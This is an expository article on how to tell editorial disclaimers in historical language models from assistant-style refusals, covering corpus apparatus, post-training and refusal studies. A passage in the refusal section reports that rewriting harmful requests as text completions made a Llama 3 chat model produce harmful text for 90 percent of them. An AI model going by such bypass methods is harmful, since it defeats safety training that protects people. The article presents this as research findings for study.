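# Editorial disclaimers and assistant-style refusals in historical language models: telling them apart by register, position and grammatical person

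## Historical language models and the sources of modern phrasing

A historical language model is trained from scratch only on text dated before a chosen year, called its knowledge cutoff. Researchers also call these models "vintage" or "history" language models. The word "vintage" comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans, whose talk *Vintage Large Language Models* considered cutoffs as recent as 2019 and as early as 200 AD. Many of the models released so far have cutoffs in the first third of the twentieth century, partly because copyright law makes English text from before 1931 easy to obtain, as Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chronologic*. The work now extends beyond English. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish print from 1800 to 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese.

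People build historical language models because an ordinary model has already learned what happened after the period being studied. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare it to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot un-know the Second World War, and argue that no prompt fully removes the hindsight. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that even after further training of a modern model, human readers could tell its output from genuine passages when they saw the two side by side.

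A model that was never trained on later text has no hindsight to suppress. Evans proposed checking such a model's forecasts against later events, seeing whether a model with a cutoff of 1600 could arrive at Newton's laws, and measuring how surprising Shakespeare's plays were given what came before them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) asked whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to write programs from a few examples. These tests are limited in what they can show about people. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) argues that such models capture the structure of the surviving archive rather than past minds or populations, and that literacy, genre and preservation have skewed that archive.

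All of these uses depend on the training text being as old as its date suggests. When someone asks such a model about empire or the education of women and the output contains a caution about outdated attitudes or a refusal, it is worth asking where the wording came from. It may have entered at either of two stages of training.

### Two stages of training, two kinds of prompt

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large corpus. A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then makes the base model answer as an assistant. The model usually learns from examples of instructions with suitable replies. Often, it also generates several replies for a person or another model to judge, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable.

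Even after post-training, the model only continues text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes the fixed layout, called a chat template, in which a chat model receives its prompt. The template turns the whole conversation into a single string, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and whatever the model writes after it counts as the reply. Without that marker, according to the guide, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A continuation prompt is just the start of a document, with no turns or markers.

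Imagine a model pretrained on books from before 1931 and then post-trained to converse. Given only the words "To quiet a teething child, give", it continues as a household manual might, with "a few drops of syrup of poppies in warm milk, and keep the room dark". Given the question "How can I quiet a teething child?" in the chat template, it answers, "You should rub the gums gently, and send for a doctor if there is fever." The same model produces both outputs, but the preceding text differs, and post-training has taught the model that advice to a questioner follows the assistant's marker. A base model would not have learned to treat the marker as a cue to answer. It might add a second question or continue the text as a printed dialogue.

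Temporal leakage is the presence in a historical model of facts, wording or values from after its cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a paper on models with dated cutoffs, treats leakage from the two stages as separate terms. For any item $r$ in a test, let $t_r^{\text{pre}}$ equal 1 if the item is in the pretraining text and 0 if not, and let $t_r^{\text{ift}}$ do the same for the instruction-tuning text. The item has leaked if either value is 1:

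$$t_r = \max\{t_r^{\text{pre}},\, t_r^{\text{ift}}\}$$

The maximum is enough to keep a forecasting test valid, but it is too coarse to explain a stray phrase, because one cannot tell from a value of 1 which stage introduced the phrase.

The formula also concerns particular items of text, while a manner of speaking can leak without any particular item. To keep later knowledge out of post-training, the pipeline in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a modern model to sort the examples and keeps only the "timeless" ones, which mention no real events, individuals, dates or trends. This is a sensible filter for facts, but an apology followed by a refusal contains none of those things and would presumably pass. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Language Model from 1913* that filtering out explicit facts, or having a modern model imitate old prose,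 is insufficient because the leak persists in the distribution of the language itself.

### Two sentences and three features

Two more invented sentences set out the problem:

- "This edition preserves language that modern readers may find offensive."
- "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that."

An editorial disclaimer and an assistant-style apology would both look odd in the output of a model with a cutoff of 1913, but they may have different sources. Publishers print such disclaimers in reissued novels, so one could have entered the corpus with a novel. Post-training is the likely source of the apology, which is typical of chat assistants. A reader who attributes both to "modern safety training" could miss this difference. Three features help tell them apart: register, position and grammatical person.

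Register is the variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. The sentence about the edition is a publishing notice, written once for all the book's readers, whereas the apology is a conversational reply to someone who has just asked for something.

The notice and the apology differ in grammatical person. The notice has no "I"; its subject is the edition, and it refers to its audience in the third person, as "modern readers". The apology has a first-person speaker and a "you", and its "that" refers to a request, without which the sentence hardly makes sense.

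Position has two meanings here. The first is where a passage appears in a source document, such as before the title page, in a footnote, or in the licence at the end. Corpus builders use this meaning when they clean their texts. Kocur, for instance, cut the boilerplate that scanning services had put at the head of files. The second is where a passage appears in a model's reply, which is the meaning used by researchers who measure refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) scores refusal as the percentage of responses with keywords such as "I can't" or "I am sorry" at the beginning.

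A notice's position in a model's reply is easy to confuse with its position in the source text. For example, a model might answer a question about a novel in three paragraphs and end with the notice about offensive language, which may have appeared at the front of a book. The notice's position in the reply is visible, but its position in the source is a guess until someone finds the source. The two positions correspond best when the model is given a title page to continue, because it then predicts what usually follows title pages in its corpus. There is no such correspondence under a chat template.

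### Four possible sources

A modern-sounding passage in the output of a historical model can come from at least four places.

1. Apparatus in the pretraining corpus. Later editors, publishers, libraries and digitization projects add introductions, notices, stamps and licences to old works, and this material can enter the corpus under the old work's date.
2. Post-training data or ratings. Modern example replies, or the preferences of a modern judge, can give the model an assistant's manner even if the pretraining corpus was clean.
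3. Assistant-written text in the pretraining corpus. A modern model that transcribes, describes or paraphrases old documents may leave sentences of its own among them.
4. Authentic period prose that only sounds modern. People before the cutoff also apologized, declined and warned their readers, and some of what they wrote resembles later formulas.

Apparatus is the easiest of these to document, because corpus builders keep finding it. Levine and colleagues note that later text can get into old documents through editorial introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library ownership stamps, mottoes, catalogue numbers and donors' notes. For the Polish corpus, Kocur used marks such as copyright lines, ISBN patterns and the phrase "all rights reserved" to decide which documents to exclude. Most of these are short formulas, which a program can match. A disclaimer written in full sentences,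 in a preface with no ISBN nearby, would be harder to catch this way.

Whole texts can bring later wording into a corpus in a similar way. Kocur's transcribed source, an online library of Polish literature, files works by literary epoch. The epoch describes the original work, not the translator's wording, so 79 translations still in copyright got through. These texts are not apparatus, but they cause the same problem by putting later wording under an earlier date, and the solution is also to fix the corpus.

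The evidence for post-training is more direct. Levine and colleagues avoided existing instruction data because it would bring in modern style and expectations of a chat assistant. They drew their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but used a current model to judge replies. After that stage, an early version of their model answered in listicles. Ratings can therefore introduce a modern form even when the first examples are old. The old examples also affect the style. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, finds that the chat persona sounds close to the late Victorian parlour, although the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. A courteous "I regret" in a reply could therefore come from a manual of 1859.

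Assistant-written text is hard to classify because it can have the form of a chat reply and still come from pretraining. Such text can enter the pretraining data through transcription. Levine and colleagues found that modern systems which read page images with a language model are prone to insert modern facts. When the British Library tried such models on its playbills, it sometimes had difficulty stopping one model from adding descriptions or summaries of the image, though another model did not have this problem. Neither report describes inserted refusals.

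Refusal language can turn up in training text written entirely by models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes a prompt for auditing synthetic messages meant to read as if human users had written them. The model that generated them had sometimes broken character, so the auditor had to look for phrases such as "As an AI language model" and for leaked deliberation about whether to comply. That dataset was not historical, but the same problem could arise if builders of historical models, who are short of data, followed Evans's suggestion to have another model paraphrase old documents.

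Kocur's audit shows how period prose can be mistaken for modern writing. A search for years after the cutoff turned up a loan of 1908 with repayments running to 1968, a comic piece of 1905 set in 1953, and an encyclopedia's "1989" that was a misreading of 1289. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. After reading the suspicious contexts by hand, Kocur removed more terms from the list of modern words than were added. These false alarms involve names and dates, which a reader can often check by looking at the page. An apology or a caution to the reader may contain no such detail, and then the only check is how often people wrote that way at the time.

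The remedy depends on the source of the phrasing. If a warning comes from editorial apparatus, the builders need to clean the corpus and pretrain, because cleaning the published corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it. Kocur ran the audit before training for this reason. If the warning comes from assistant-written text, the builders also need to work on the corpus, but they have to search machine transcriptions and synthetic passages rather than prefaces and stamps. As a safeguard for synthetic text, Evans proposes training a weaker model on clean text from the period and letting that model write the additional material.

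If a refusal comes from post-training, cleaning the corpus won't remove it, and builders have to change the examples or the judge. Luo and colleagues did this by restricting replies to words found in a passage from before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Whether a refusal is a fault depends on what the builders want. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, regard modern safety filters as a form of historical revisionism, while Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future releases.

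Authentic period prose needs neither remedy. A filter that removed it would make the model less faithful to its period, and the builders would probably think the filter had worked.

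## What editorial disclaimers look like

People usually picture an editorial disclaimer as a short passage in the third person, printed at the edge of a document and addressed to readers in general. An example close to this is the notice that Wilder Publications, a small publisher of reissued classics, printed in 2008 under the copyright line of a paperback containing the US Constitution, the Declaration of Independence and the Articles of Confederation. It begins "This book is a product of its time" and adds that the book would reflect different values if it were written today. It then suggests that before parents let their children read the book, they talk to them about how views on race, gender and other matters have changed.

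The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduced the notice in *Quite a Warning Label* (2010) and observed that the wording was apparently boilerplate, because it also appeared in the *Federalist Papers* and the children's novel *The Wind in the Willows*. Fox News' *Publishing company under fire for putting warning label on Constitution* added *Common Sense* to the list. A notice that goes into every reprint is not evidence that a particular book is offensive. A model trained on such reprints would presumably associate the wording with copyright pages more than with offensive passages. Unlike the usual disclaimer, this notice gives advice to parents rather than to readers in general.

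### Genette's account of paratext

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette gave the name "paratext" to the material that surrounds a text and presents it to readers, such as titles, prefaces, notes and cover copy. In his *Introduction to the Paratext*, published in English in 1991, he proposed describing each element by its location, date, form, sender, recipient and purpose.

Genette divided paratext by place into the peritext, which is inside the volume, and the epitext, which circulates outside it in forms such as interviews and letters. The sender may be the author, the publisher or a third person, as when a scholar introduces someone else's novel. The addressee may be the general public or a narrower group, such as critics. The purpose of a paratext may be to state a fact, make an intention known, give advice or lay down a rule.

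Position, meaning place in a source document, is Genette's "where". Grammatical person depends on whether the sender and the addressee appear in the sentence. Register depends on the sender, the addressee and the purpose, so a licence and a bookplate sound very different even when the same institution writes them.

Genette also counted something as paratext only if the author, or an associate of the author, accepted responsibility for it. Modern apparatus often fails this condition. The framers of the Constitution, for example, had no say in Wilder's notice. Corpus builders use the word more loosely. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, apply it to footnotes, indexes, publishers' notices and anything else that mediates between a text and its readers. They work on the Harvard Library scans that supply 97.7 percent of the training text used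 by Luo and colleagues. The looser sense suits the study of training data, as long as one checks when each element appeared, because some paratext belongs in a historical corpus, such as a preface printed with a first edition of 1880.

### Notices addressed to "you"

Google puts a notice in front of many of the library books it has scanned. The long version, found in a copy of Charles Graul's 1865 translation of the Tamil classic *Thirukkural*, begins in the third person by describing how the book survived on library shelves. Under the heading "Usage guidelines", Google switches to "we" and asks "you" to use the files for non-commercial purposes, refrain from automated queries and leave the watermark in place. Near the end, Google makes a kind of refusal, saying that because copyright varies by country, "we can't offer guidance on whether any specific use" of a book is allowed.

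That clause is in the first person, uses the word "can't" and withholds a kind of help. A chat assistant might decline to give legal advice in nearly the same words. But "we" here stands for a company, and Google is declining in advance, to all future readers, rather than answering a request.

Google also has a short version, which on an 1855 medical report is a single sentence describing the file as a reproduction of a library book, with no "we" or "you". Both versions come from Google and appear in the same place, but the short one only identifies the scan. In the long one, Google uses "we" and "you" because it is asking the reader to do things.

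The long notice opens one row of *TimeCapsuleLLM-v1-dataset*, which Hayk Grigorian published as training data for an early TimeCapsule model. Character recognition had turned the first line into "a book lhal w;ls preserved for general ions", so a search for the notice's exact opening words would miss this copy. Another row, from an 1829 treatise on printing and dyeing, contains a garbled line that looks like the stamp of the Getty Center's library.

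Project Gutenberg, the volunteer digital library, attaches two texts to its books. One, the header, is a short permission at the top of the file. It refers first to the general public ("anyone anywhere") and then to "you", who may copy the book, give it away or reuse it. In the file of Wordsworth's *The law of copyright* (1916), the header gives a release date of September 2025 and credits volunteers by name, a few lines above the original imprint.

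The full licence is a contract that the reader enters by reading or using the file, and almost every clause uses "you" to state what the reader may, must or must not do. The Project Gutenberg Literary Archive Foundation, which runs the library, usually refers to itself by name, but it writes as "we" in one clause about copyright and in the closing sections on donations and the website. There it states that "we cannot make any statements concerning tax treatment" of gifts from abroad, another institutional refusal made without a request.

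The wording of these texts varies more than their legal purpose suggests. *Removing Manually Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts* (Kaser and Lemire, 2007) reports that volunteers often pasted or retyped the Project Gutenberg header by hand. None of the first ten files posted on February 27, 2007 matched the official template. In most of them, the first line lacked a comma and had "THIS" for "THE". Earlier versions of the header also included chattier material, such as the estimate that "We produce about two million dollars for each hour we work".

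Kaser and Lemire therefore looked for repetition instead of fixed phrases. Their program collects up to 300 substantial lines from each end of every file and marks a line as frequent if it occurs more than ten times across the collection. It scans down from the top until it finds ten infrequent lines in a row, then removes everything up to and including the last frequent line before them as preamble. It does the same from the bottom. The method depends on boilerplate being repeated and being at the edges of the file. It will remove a unique sentence that sits between standard lines, but it would keep an editor's disclaimer written for a single book if the disclaimer filled at least ten lines, because it would classify those lines as the start of the book.

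### Transcribers, libraries and model builders

Distributed Proofreaders is a volunteer group that prepares many of Project Gutenberg's texts. Its guideline page *Transcriber's Note* defines a transcriber's note as anything added to the final e-text that was not in the original book. Most notes deal with misprints, odd characters or inconsistent spelling. The guidelines also allow corrections of factual errors and "Do Not Try This At Home" warnings, though only "with extreme caution". Such a warning beside an old remedy or a chemistry experiment would have the same content as a chat assistant's safety caution, even though a proofreader wrote it. Volunteers are supposed to label their additions "Transcriber's Note", so in an intact file the label identifies the source. A cleaning program that deleted the label but left the note would remove the best clue to who wrote it.

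Library disclaimers are longer. Lowry-Duda and colleagues include a two-part statement on harmful language, partly adapted from one by Harvard Library. The first part, about the books, warns that some materials may contain outdated or offensive language. It refers to its audience in the third person, as "users", and uses "we" once, to encourage critical awareness. The second part, about the catalogue descriptions, uses the first person five times. The change makes sense because library staff did not write the books, but they did write or reuse the descriptions and are accountable for them.

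This statement is part of a dataset's documentation, so it is closer to Genette's epitext than to a book's front matter. It is unlikely to enter a corpus under an old date unless someone collects catalogue or documentation pages together with the volumes.

The people who build historical models also write warnings. Luo and colleagues warn that "Our model reflects one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce content offensive by modern standards. Constantin (2026) trained a small model on pre-1900 English as a hobby. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin writes more personally, "I can't guarantee that my model is strictly limited to the year 1900", but in the same disclaimer switches to impersonal wording to warn that the model "will" generate offensive content.

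Researchers on modern models also use wholly impersonal warnings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) has a single line above its title: "This paper contains text that might be offensive." All of these warnings date from the 2020s and accompany a model or a paper, so none of them is part of an old book. They can still confuse a reader who sees a builder's warning next to generated text on a web page or in a screenshot.

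### Who speaks, and to whom

The table compares the specimens. Its pronoun column counts first-, second- and third-person pronouns, in that order. The counts include possessives and reflexives, such as "our" and "themselves", but exclude words such as "this", "who" and "anyone".

| Specimen | Speaker | Addressee | Pronouns | Tense | Typical verbs | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volokh's copy of the Wilder notice | Publisher, unnamed | Parents | 0 / 0 / 5 | Present, with a conditional | reflect, discuss, allow | Under the copyright line |
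| Google, short notice | Unnamed | None | 0 / 0 / 1 | Present, with a past clause | digitize, preserve | Before the front cover |
| Google, long notice | "We", the company | "You", the user of the file | 10 / 9 / 9 | Past for the book's history, then present | ask, refrain, do not assume | Before the book |
| "Digitized by Google" mark | None | None | 0 / 0 / 0 | None | digitized | Potentially every page |
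| Project Gutenberg header | Unnamed | "Anyone", then "you" | 0 / 4 / 3 | Present | may copy, give away, check | Top of the file |
| Project Gutenberg licence | The Foundation, sometimes "we" | "You", as party to a contract | 14 / over 60 / about 20 | Present | agree, comply, must, disclaim | Mostly the end of the file |
| Transcriber's note, as Distributed Proofreaders define it | Final preparer of the text | Readers of the e-text | Varies | Varies | correct, explain, represent | No fixed place; labelled |
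| Harmful-language statement in Lowry-Duda and colleagues | "We", the institution | "Users", in the third person | 6 / 0 / 6 | Present | may contain, encourage, acknowledge | Dataset documentation |
| Luo and colleagues' warning | "Our", the researchers | None | 2 / 0 / 2 | Present and future | reflect, may generate | Limitations section of the paper |
| Constantin's disclaimer | "I", the builder | None | 6 / 0 / 3 | Present and future | hallucinate, can't guarantee | Blog post about the model |

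The third-person description fits the Wilder notice and Google's short notice. It does not fit the long Google notice, where first- and second-person pronouns outnumber third-person ones by 19 to 9, and it fits the Project Gutenberg licence even less. The raw totals partly reflect the licence's much greater length, but the proportions differ too. "You" and "your" make up roughly two-thirds of the licence's pronouns, while the harmful-language statement uses neither word.

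In these ten specimens, institutions commenting on the content of old books mostly use the third person and verbs such as "reflect" and "may contain". They use "you" when they set conditions of use. A singular "I" occurs only in Constantin's disclaimer, which concerns a model rather than a book. Ten specimens are too few to give rates, and a scholar who signs a new introduction may well write "I" throughout. Still, the absence of "you" is a poor test for editorial apparatus in general but a better one for disclaimers that apologize for a book's attitudes.

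### At the edges, and on every page

Most of these texts originally appear at the front or back of a volume. Lowry-Duda and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the front and back matter of the Harvard books from the main text. It classified an average of about 14 pages per volume as front or back matter, or 3.55 percent of all pages, and about 41 percent of those were blank. The program works inward from each cover and stops at the first page it classifies as main text, so one misclassified page can leave the rest of the front or back matter in the main text. In practice, this happens more often than the reverse error. A library stamp or handwritten call number garbled by character recognition is enough to cause it.

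The library's own lending slip tells borrowers to return the book by the last date stamped and warns of a fine of five cents a day. When Lowry-Duda and colleagues searched the main text for repeated paragraphs, two versions of this slip were the most common, with a combined 40,128 copies. Every copy came from a back cover but was included in the dataset as the last paragraph of the author's text. The team deleted both versions, a rare exception to its policy of labelling duplicates and leaving them in place.

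Some apparatus appears throughout a text. Google's watermark, a small image with the words "Digitized by Google", can appear at the foot of every page in the company's scanned files. Character recognition turns the image into a line of text, and the phrase has turned up in the output of a historical model. It has no pronoun, finite verb or addressee. Apart from its wording, it resembles a running head, the line at the top of each page that gives the book's title or chapter name.

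A plain-text file has no page margins, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which describes the first release of the Harvard collection, reports that page numbers, running heads and headings were often mixed into the body text. If a sentence continues from one page to the next, the stray line appears in the middle of it.

To remove such lines in the later release, Lowry-Duda and colleagues checked the top and bottom five lines of each page and deleted a line if near-identical copies occurred at least three times within five pages. This removed 272.6 million lines, about 277 per volume. A "Digitized by Google" mark on consecutive pages would also be deleted if character recognition produced nearly the same text each time, but some copies would remain if the text varied a good deal.

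Editorial footnotes are harder to detect than running heads. A modern editor's note can appear anywhere in a book, and in plain text it can split a sentence in two, just as a running head does. But each note occurs only once, so a filter based on repetition will miss it. When an editor comments on an author's racial vocabulary in a footnote, the disclaimer is therefore deep inside the book and hard to find.

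### How training pieces change position

Even a notice at the front or back of a book may lose that position in training, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. In Luo and colleagues' work, the limit was 8,192. The 983,004 volumes of the Harvard collection contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 each, so an average book would fill about 30 pieces of that length.

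Suppose that a builder cuts each book into consecutive pieces of $C$ tokens. A passage that begins $p$ tokens after the start of the book will be in piece number $k$, at a distance $q$ from the start of that piece:

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{p}{C} \right\rfloor + 1, \qquad q = p \bmod C$$

A notice at the very front has $p = 0$, so it stays at the start of the first piece. A licence that begins 242,000 tokens into the book falls in the thirtieth piece, 4,432 tokens from its start and slightly past the middle. If the builder fills the rest of that piece with the opening of another book, as is common, the licence has ordinary text on both sides.

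Luo and colleagues add a special token before each document and another after it. A piece that contains one of these tokens shows the model where a document begins or ends. If a book is split into 30 pieces, 28 would contain neither token. Such a piece may start in the middle of a chapter, and nothing in it shows how far it is from the beginning or end of the book.

Cutting can also divide a notice. If cuts fall at random with respect to a passage of $\ell$ tokens, the chance that one splits it is about $\ell / C$. The Wilder notice is perhaps 70 tokens long, so the chance is below one percent. The Project Gutenberg licence is roughly 3,500 tokens long, so a cut would split it around 40 percent of the time. Its second half would then start a new piece, with clauses about what "you" may demand in writing and no heading to show that they belong to a licence.

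All of this leaves page marks almost unchanged. The Harvard volumes average about 393 pages, with some 626 tokens per page, so a mark on every page would occur about 13 times in each piece. An average volume would give a model about 393 copies of the mark, always in the middle of other text, but only one copy of a notice at the front.

The order of the pieces also matters. Constantin left the files for an early test model in alphabetical order, which put clean books first and a noisy dataset later, and the model grew steadily worse once training reached the noisy part. Builders usually shuffle the pieces to avoid this, so the piece that follows a book's front notice in training may come from a different book.

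A model can therefore learn a notice's position mostly in relation to the text next to it. It can learn that Google's notice comes before a title page, or that a licence follows the last line of a novel, but it has no direct way to learn that either one stands at the outer edge of a 400-page volume. When a disclaimer appears in a model's output, the lines just before it are a better guide to its source than its distance from the beginning or end.

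## What assistant refusals and hedges look like

An assistant-style refusal follows a request, whereas an editorial disclaimer usually follows something like a title page or the last line of a book. The request shapes the grammar of the refusal, which can contain an apology, a statement that the speaker is unable or unwilling to help, a reason, and an offer of something else. These parts differ in grammatical person, and some would not remind a reader of a chat assistant on their own.

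### The parts of a refusal

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the replies into categories from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. A language model did most of the sorting, after the team compared its labels with two human annotators' labels on 100 replies. In 77 percent of cases, the models replied without doing what the user asked. The sample wordings in this table come from the team's codebook.

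| Part | Sample wording | Person | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry" | First | The person asking, unnamed |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | First | Unnamed, but "that" is the request |
| Role | "As an AI language model" | None, though "I" often follows | None |
| Reason: ethics or law | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | Third | None |
| Reason: the system's rules | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | First, in "my" and "me" | Unnamed, but "that" is the request |
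| Reason: lack of ability | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | First | Unnamed, but the question is theirs |
| General principle | "No one should be harmed." | Third | None |
| Offer of an alternative | "I can help with something else instead." | First | The person asking, unnamed |
| Closing invitation | "If you have any other questions" | Second | "You" |

The apology and the refusal itself almost always contain "I", but the reason given for refusing may not. Li and colleagues found that 70 percent of refusals gave a reason based on ethics or law, 6 percent cited the system's rules, 1 percent cited a lack of ability and 23 percent gave no reason. An ethical reason can be part of a first-person sentence, or it can be a general statement about violence that mentions no speaker or addressee and would fit equally well in a sermon or a modern preface.

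The verb in a refusal is weak evidence of the reason for it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), an earlier classification, divides refusals into those two kinds, but an assistant may write "I can't" when it is able to answer but its training discourages it from doing so. Google's notice about copyright also uses "can't".

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock refusal statement from the rationale that follows it. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, varying which part of the refusal the examples contained. When asked how to blow up a house, one base model trained on both parts began, "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information". The same base model trained on rationales alone began, "It is highly illegal and dangerous". The response continued with two more impersonal sentences, then advised "you" to seek professional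 help.

The rationale-only version, which left out the stock statement, was nearly as safe. Both versions complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests in one set. In another set, the rationale-only version complied with 6 percent and the other version with 2 percent. Post-training can therefore produce a refusal without "I", and a reader who saw only its first three sentences might mistake them for a printed warning.

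In ordinary chat models, though, an opening "I" is a very good sign of a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports the first token of replies to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and almost none of its other replies, which most often began with "The" or "To". The same was true of "I" and "As" together for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But these questions all invited refusal, and a question about the speaker's opinions would draw many replies that begin with "I" and aren't refusals.

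The search patterns researchers use to find refusals are also mostly in the first person. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) lists patterns such as "I must decline", with impersonal exceptions such as "it is inappropriate to". All four of its apology patterns contain "I" or "my".

### Changes between model generations

Apologies are becoming a less useful clue to assistant refusals. In early 2024, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, according to Li and colleagues. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, answered one violent request with "I apologize, but I cannot and will not provide instructions". A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 answered a request for chatrooms that distribute child sexual abuse material with "I'm not going to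 help with this."

The reasons given for refusing also changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent. But refusal style can differ even between models of the same generation. The smaller of two Qwen3 models apologized 14 percent of the time, and the larger 61 percent.

Fixed lists of phrases go out of date for this reason. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "I'm not able" or "it is not ethical". Neither the Opus 4.6 reply nor the impersonal reply about blowing up a house begins with a phrase on the list.

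Wording from older assistants can also persist in training data. For their 2026 experiments, Kim and Kim took safety examples from a dataset published in 2024, and most of the refusals they sampled from it open with a stock statement. A historical model trained on such data would probably apologize like an assistant of 2024, even if it was finished in 2026. The absence of an apology is weak evidence against post-training, because the examples may have come from a newer assistant.

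### Where refusals fall in a reply

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that assistants rarely start to answer and then break off to refuse. They gave two of Meta's Llama 3 chat models 800 prompts each, using six methods designed to get around safety training, and searched the replies for words such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The smaller model refused within the first five tokens in 478 replies and later in 2. The larger model refused within the first five tokens in 441 replies and later in 2.

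They call this pattern "refusal position bias" and trace it to the examples used in safety training, where the refusal consistently comes within the first few tokens. When they gave a base Llama 3 model standard safety training, about 20 percent of its refusal words were not at the start of the response. That figure is not directly comparable with the first count, which allowed five tokens, but it suggests that later refusals are not always as rare as in Meta's own chat models.

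Since the examples create the bias, different examples can reduce it. The team trained models on triples of a harmful request $q$, a safe reply $r$ and a harmful reply $\hat r$, minimizing

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})\right]$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to text. The first term puts a random number of tokens, $k$, from the harmful reply before the safe one, so the model learns to switch from a harmful reply to a safe one partway through. The second makes "sorry" more probable as the next word at every point in the harmful reply. In models trained with one or both terms, between 50 and 55 percent of refusal words came after the start of the reply. Such a model can begin with "Certainly!" and follow it with "Sorry".

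Refusals can occur mid-reply, but they mostly come from training meant to produce them. Yuan and colleagues wanted models that could stop themselves after a bad start. Kim and Kim found that moving the refusal away from the beginning of the training examples made a Llama model less likely to refuse harmless questions. Its compliance on one set of such questions rose from 39 percent to 58 or 60 percent, depending on the new position.

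Some refusals come slightly after the start of a reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) includes a scheme for labelling the opening clause of replies already known to be refusals. One of its examples, "I can help with creative writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", offers help before refusing in the same sentence. Longer delays are unusual. Li and colleagues found that only 3 percent of refusals began with substantive material about the request. Studies that search only the first words of a reply, such as *No for Some, Yes for Others*, cannot show how common late refusals are because they would miss them.

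Yuan and colleagues also removed the chat template's markers and rewrote each of 200 harmful requests as a statement for the model to complete. The larger Llama 3 chat model then stopped refusing most requests and produced harmful text for 90 percent of them. After the new training, the figure was 5.5 percent. A model with ordinary safety training is therefore unlikely to refuse often in the middle of a continued document, although a base model can also produce refusals in some circumstances.

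Cautions tend to come later than refusals, though the evidence for this is examples, not counts. In the replies that Li and colleagues quote, Sonnet 3.7 refuses and then encourages the user to see a mental health professional, and Opus 4.6 refuses and then suggests a helpline. Advice to consult a doctor is also a natural way to end a full answer. A caution at the end of a reply looks much more like a notice at the end of a book than a refusal does.

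### Hedges, cautions and balanced framing

A hedge qualifies an answer or adds a caution to it without declining to answer. Assistants rarely hedge their refusals. Li and colleagues' codebook has a category for softened refusals, such as "It looks like I can't comply with your request", but none of the 16 models used one. The hedging people notice is therefore mostly in assistants' answers and explanations, and much of it is impersonal.

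Part of an assistant refusal can read much like printed prose. In one of Kim and Kim's examples, a model trained on complete refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It apologized, then added, "It's important to always follow safety guidelines and use caution when handling balloons." On its own, that sentence could come from the leaflet in a packet of balloons. Its grammar also resembles that of the safety warnings that Distributed Proofreaders allow in a transcriber's note.

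Balanced framing is even harder to attribute. An invented example is "Some argue that British rule gave India railways and courts, while others point to famine and taxation." An assistant might write this in answer to a question about empire, and a modern editor might write it in the introduction to a Victorian memoir. It has no "I" or "you", mentions neither a request nor a book, and is in an expository register in both cases, so grammatical person and register hardly help. The surrounding sentences may help if they mention "your question" or "this edition".

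It can be hard to tell whether a heavily hedged reply is a refusal. Kim and Kim use the term "pseudo-compliance" for replies that seem to answer but partly refuse, deflect or dwell on ethical caveats. When five graduate students judged 550 replies to harmless questions, an automatic judge with strict instructions agreed with them well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge the team used for harmful requests reached only 0.48. A count of refusals may therefore depend a good deal on how the judge treats caveats.

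The same source can produce both personal and impersonal hedges. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens asked modern models to write as if in 1914. Depending on the model, up to 20 percent of the outputs contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that" or "I am not familiar with" something "as of 1914". The first resembles an editor's footnote and the second a chatbot's apology, although modern assistants wrote both.

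### The grammar of instruction-tuned prose

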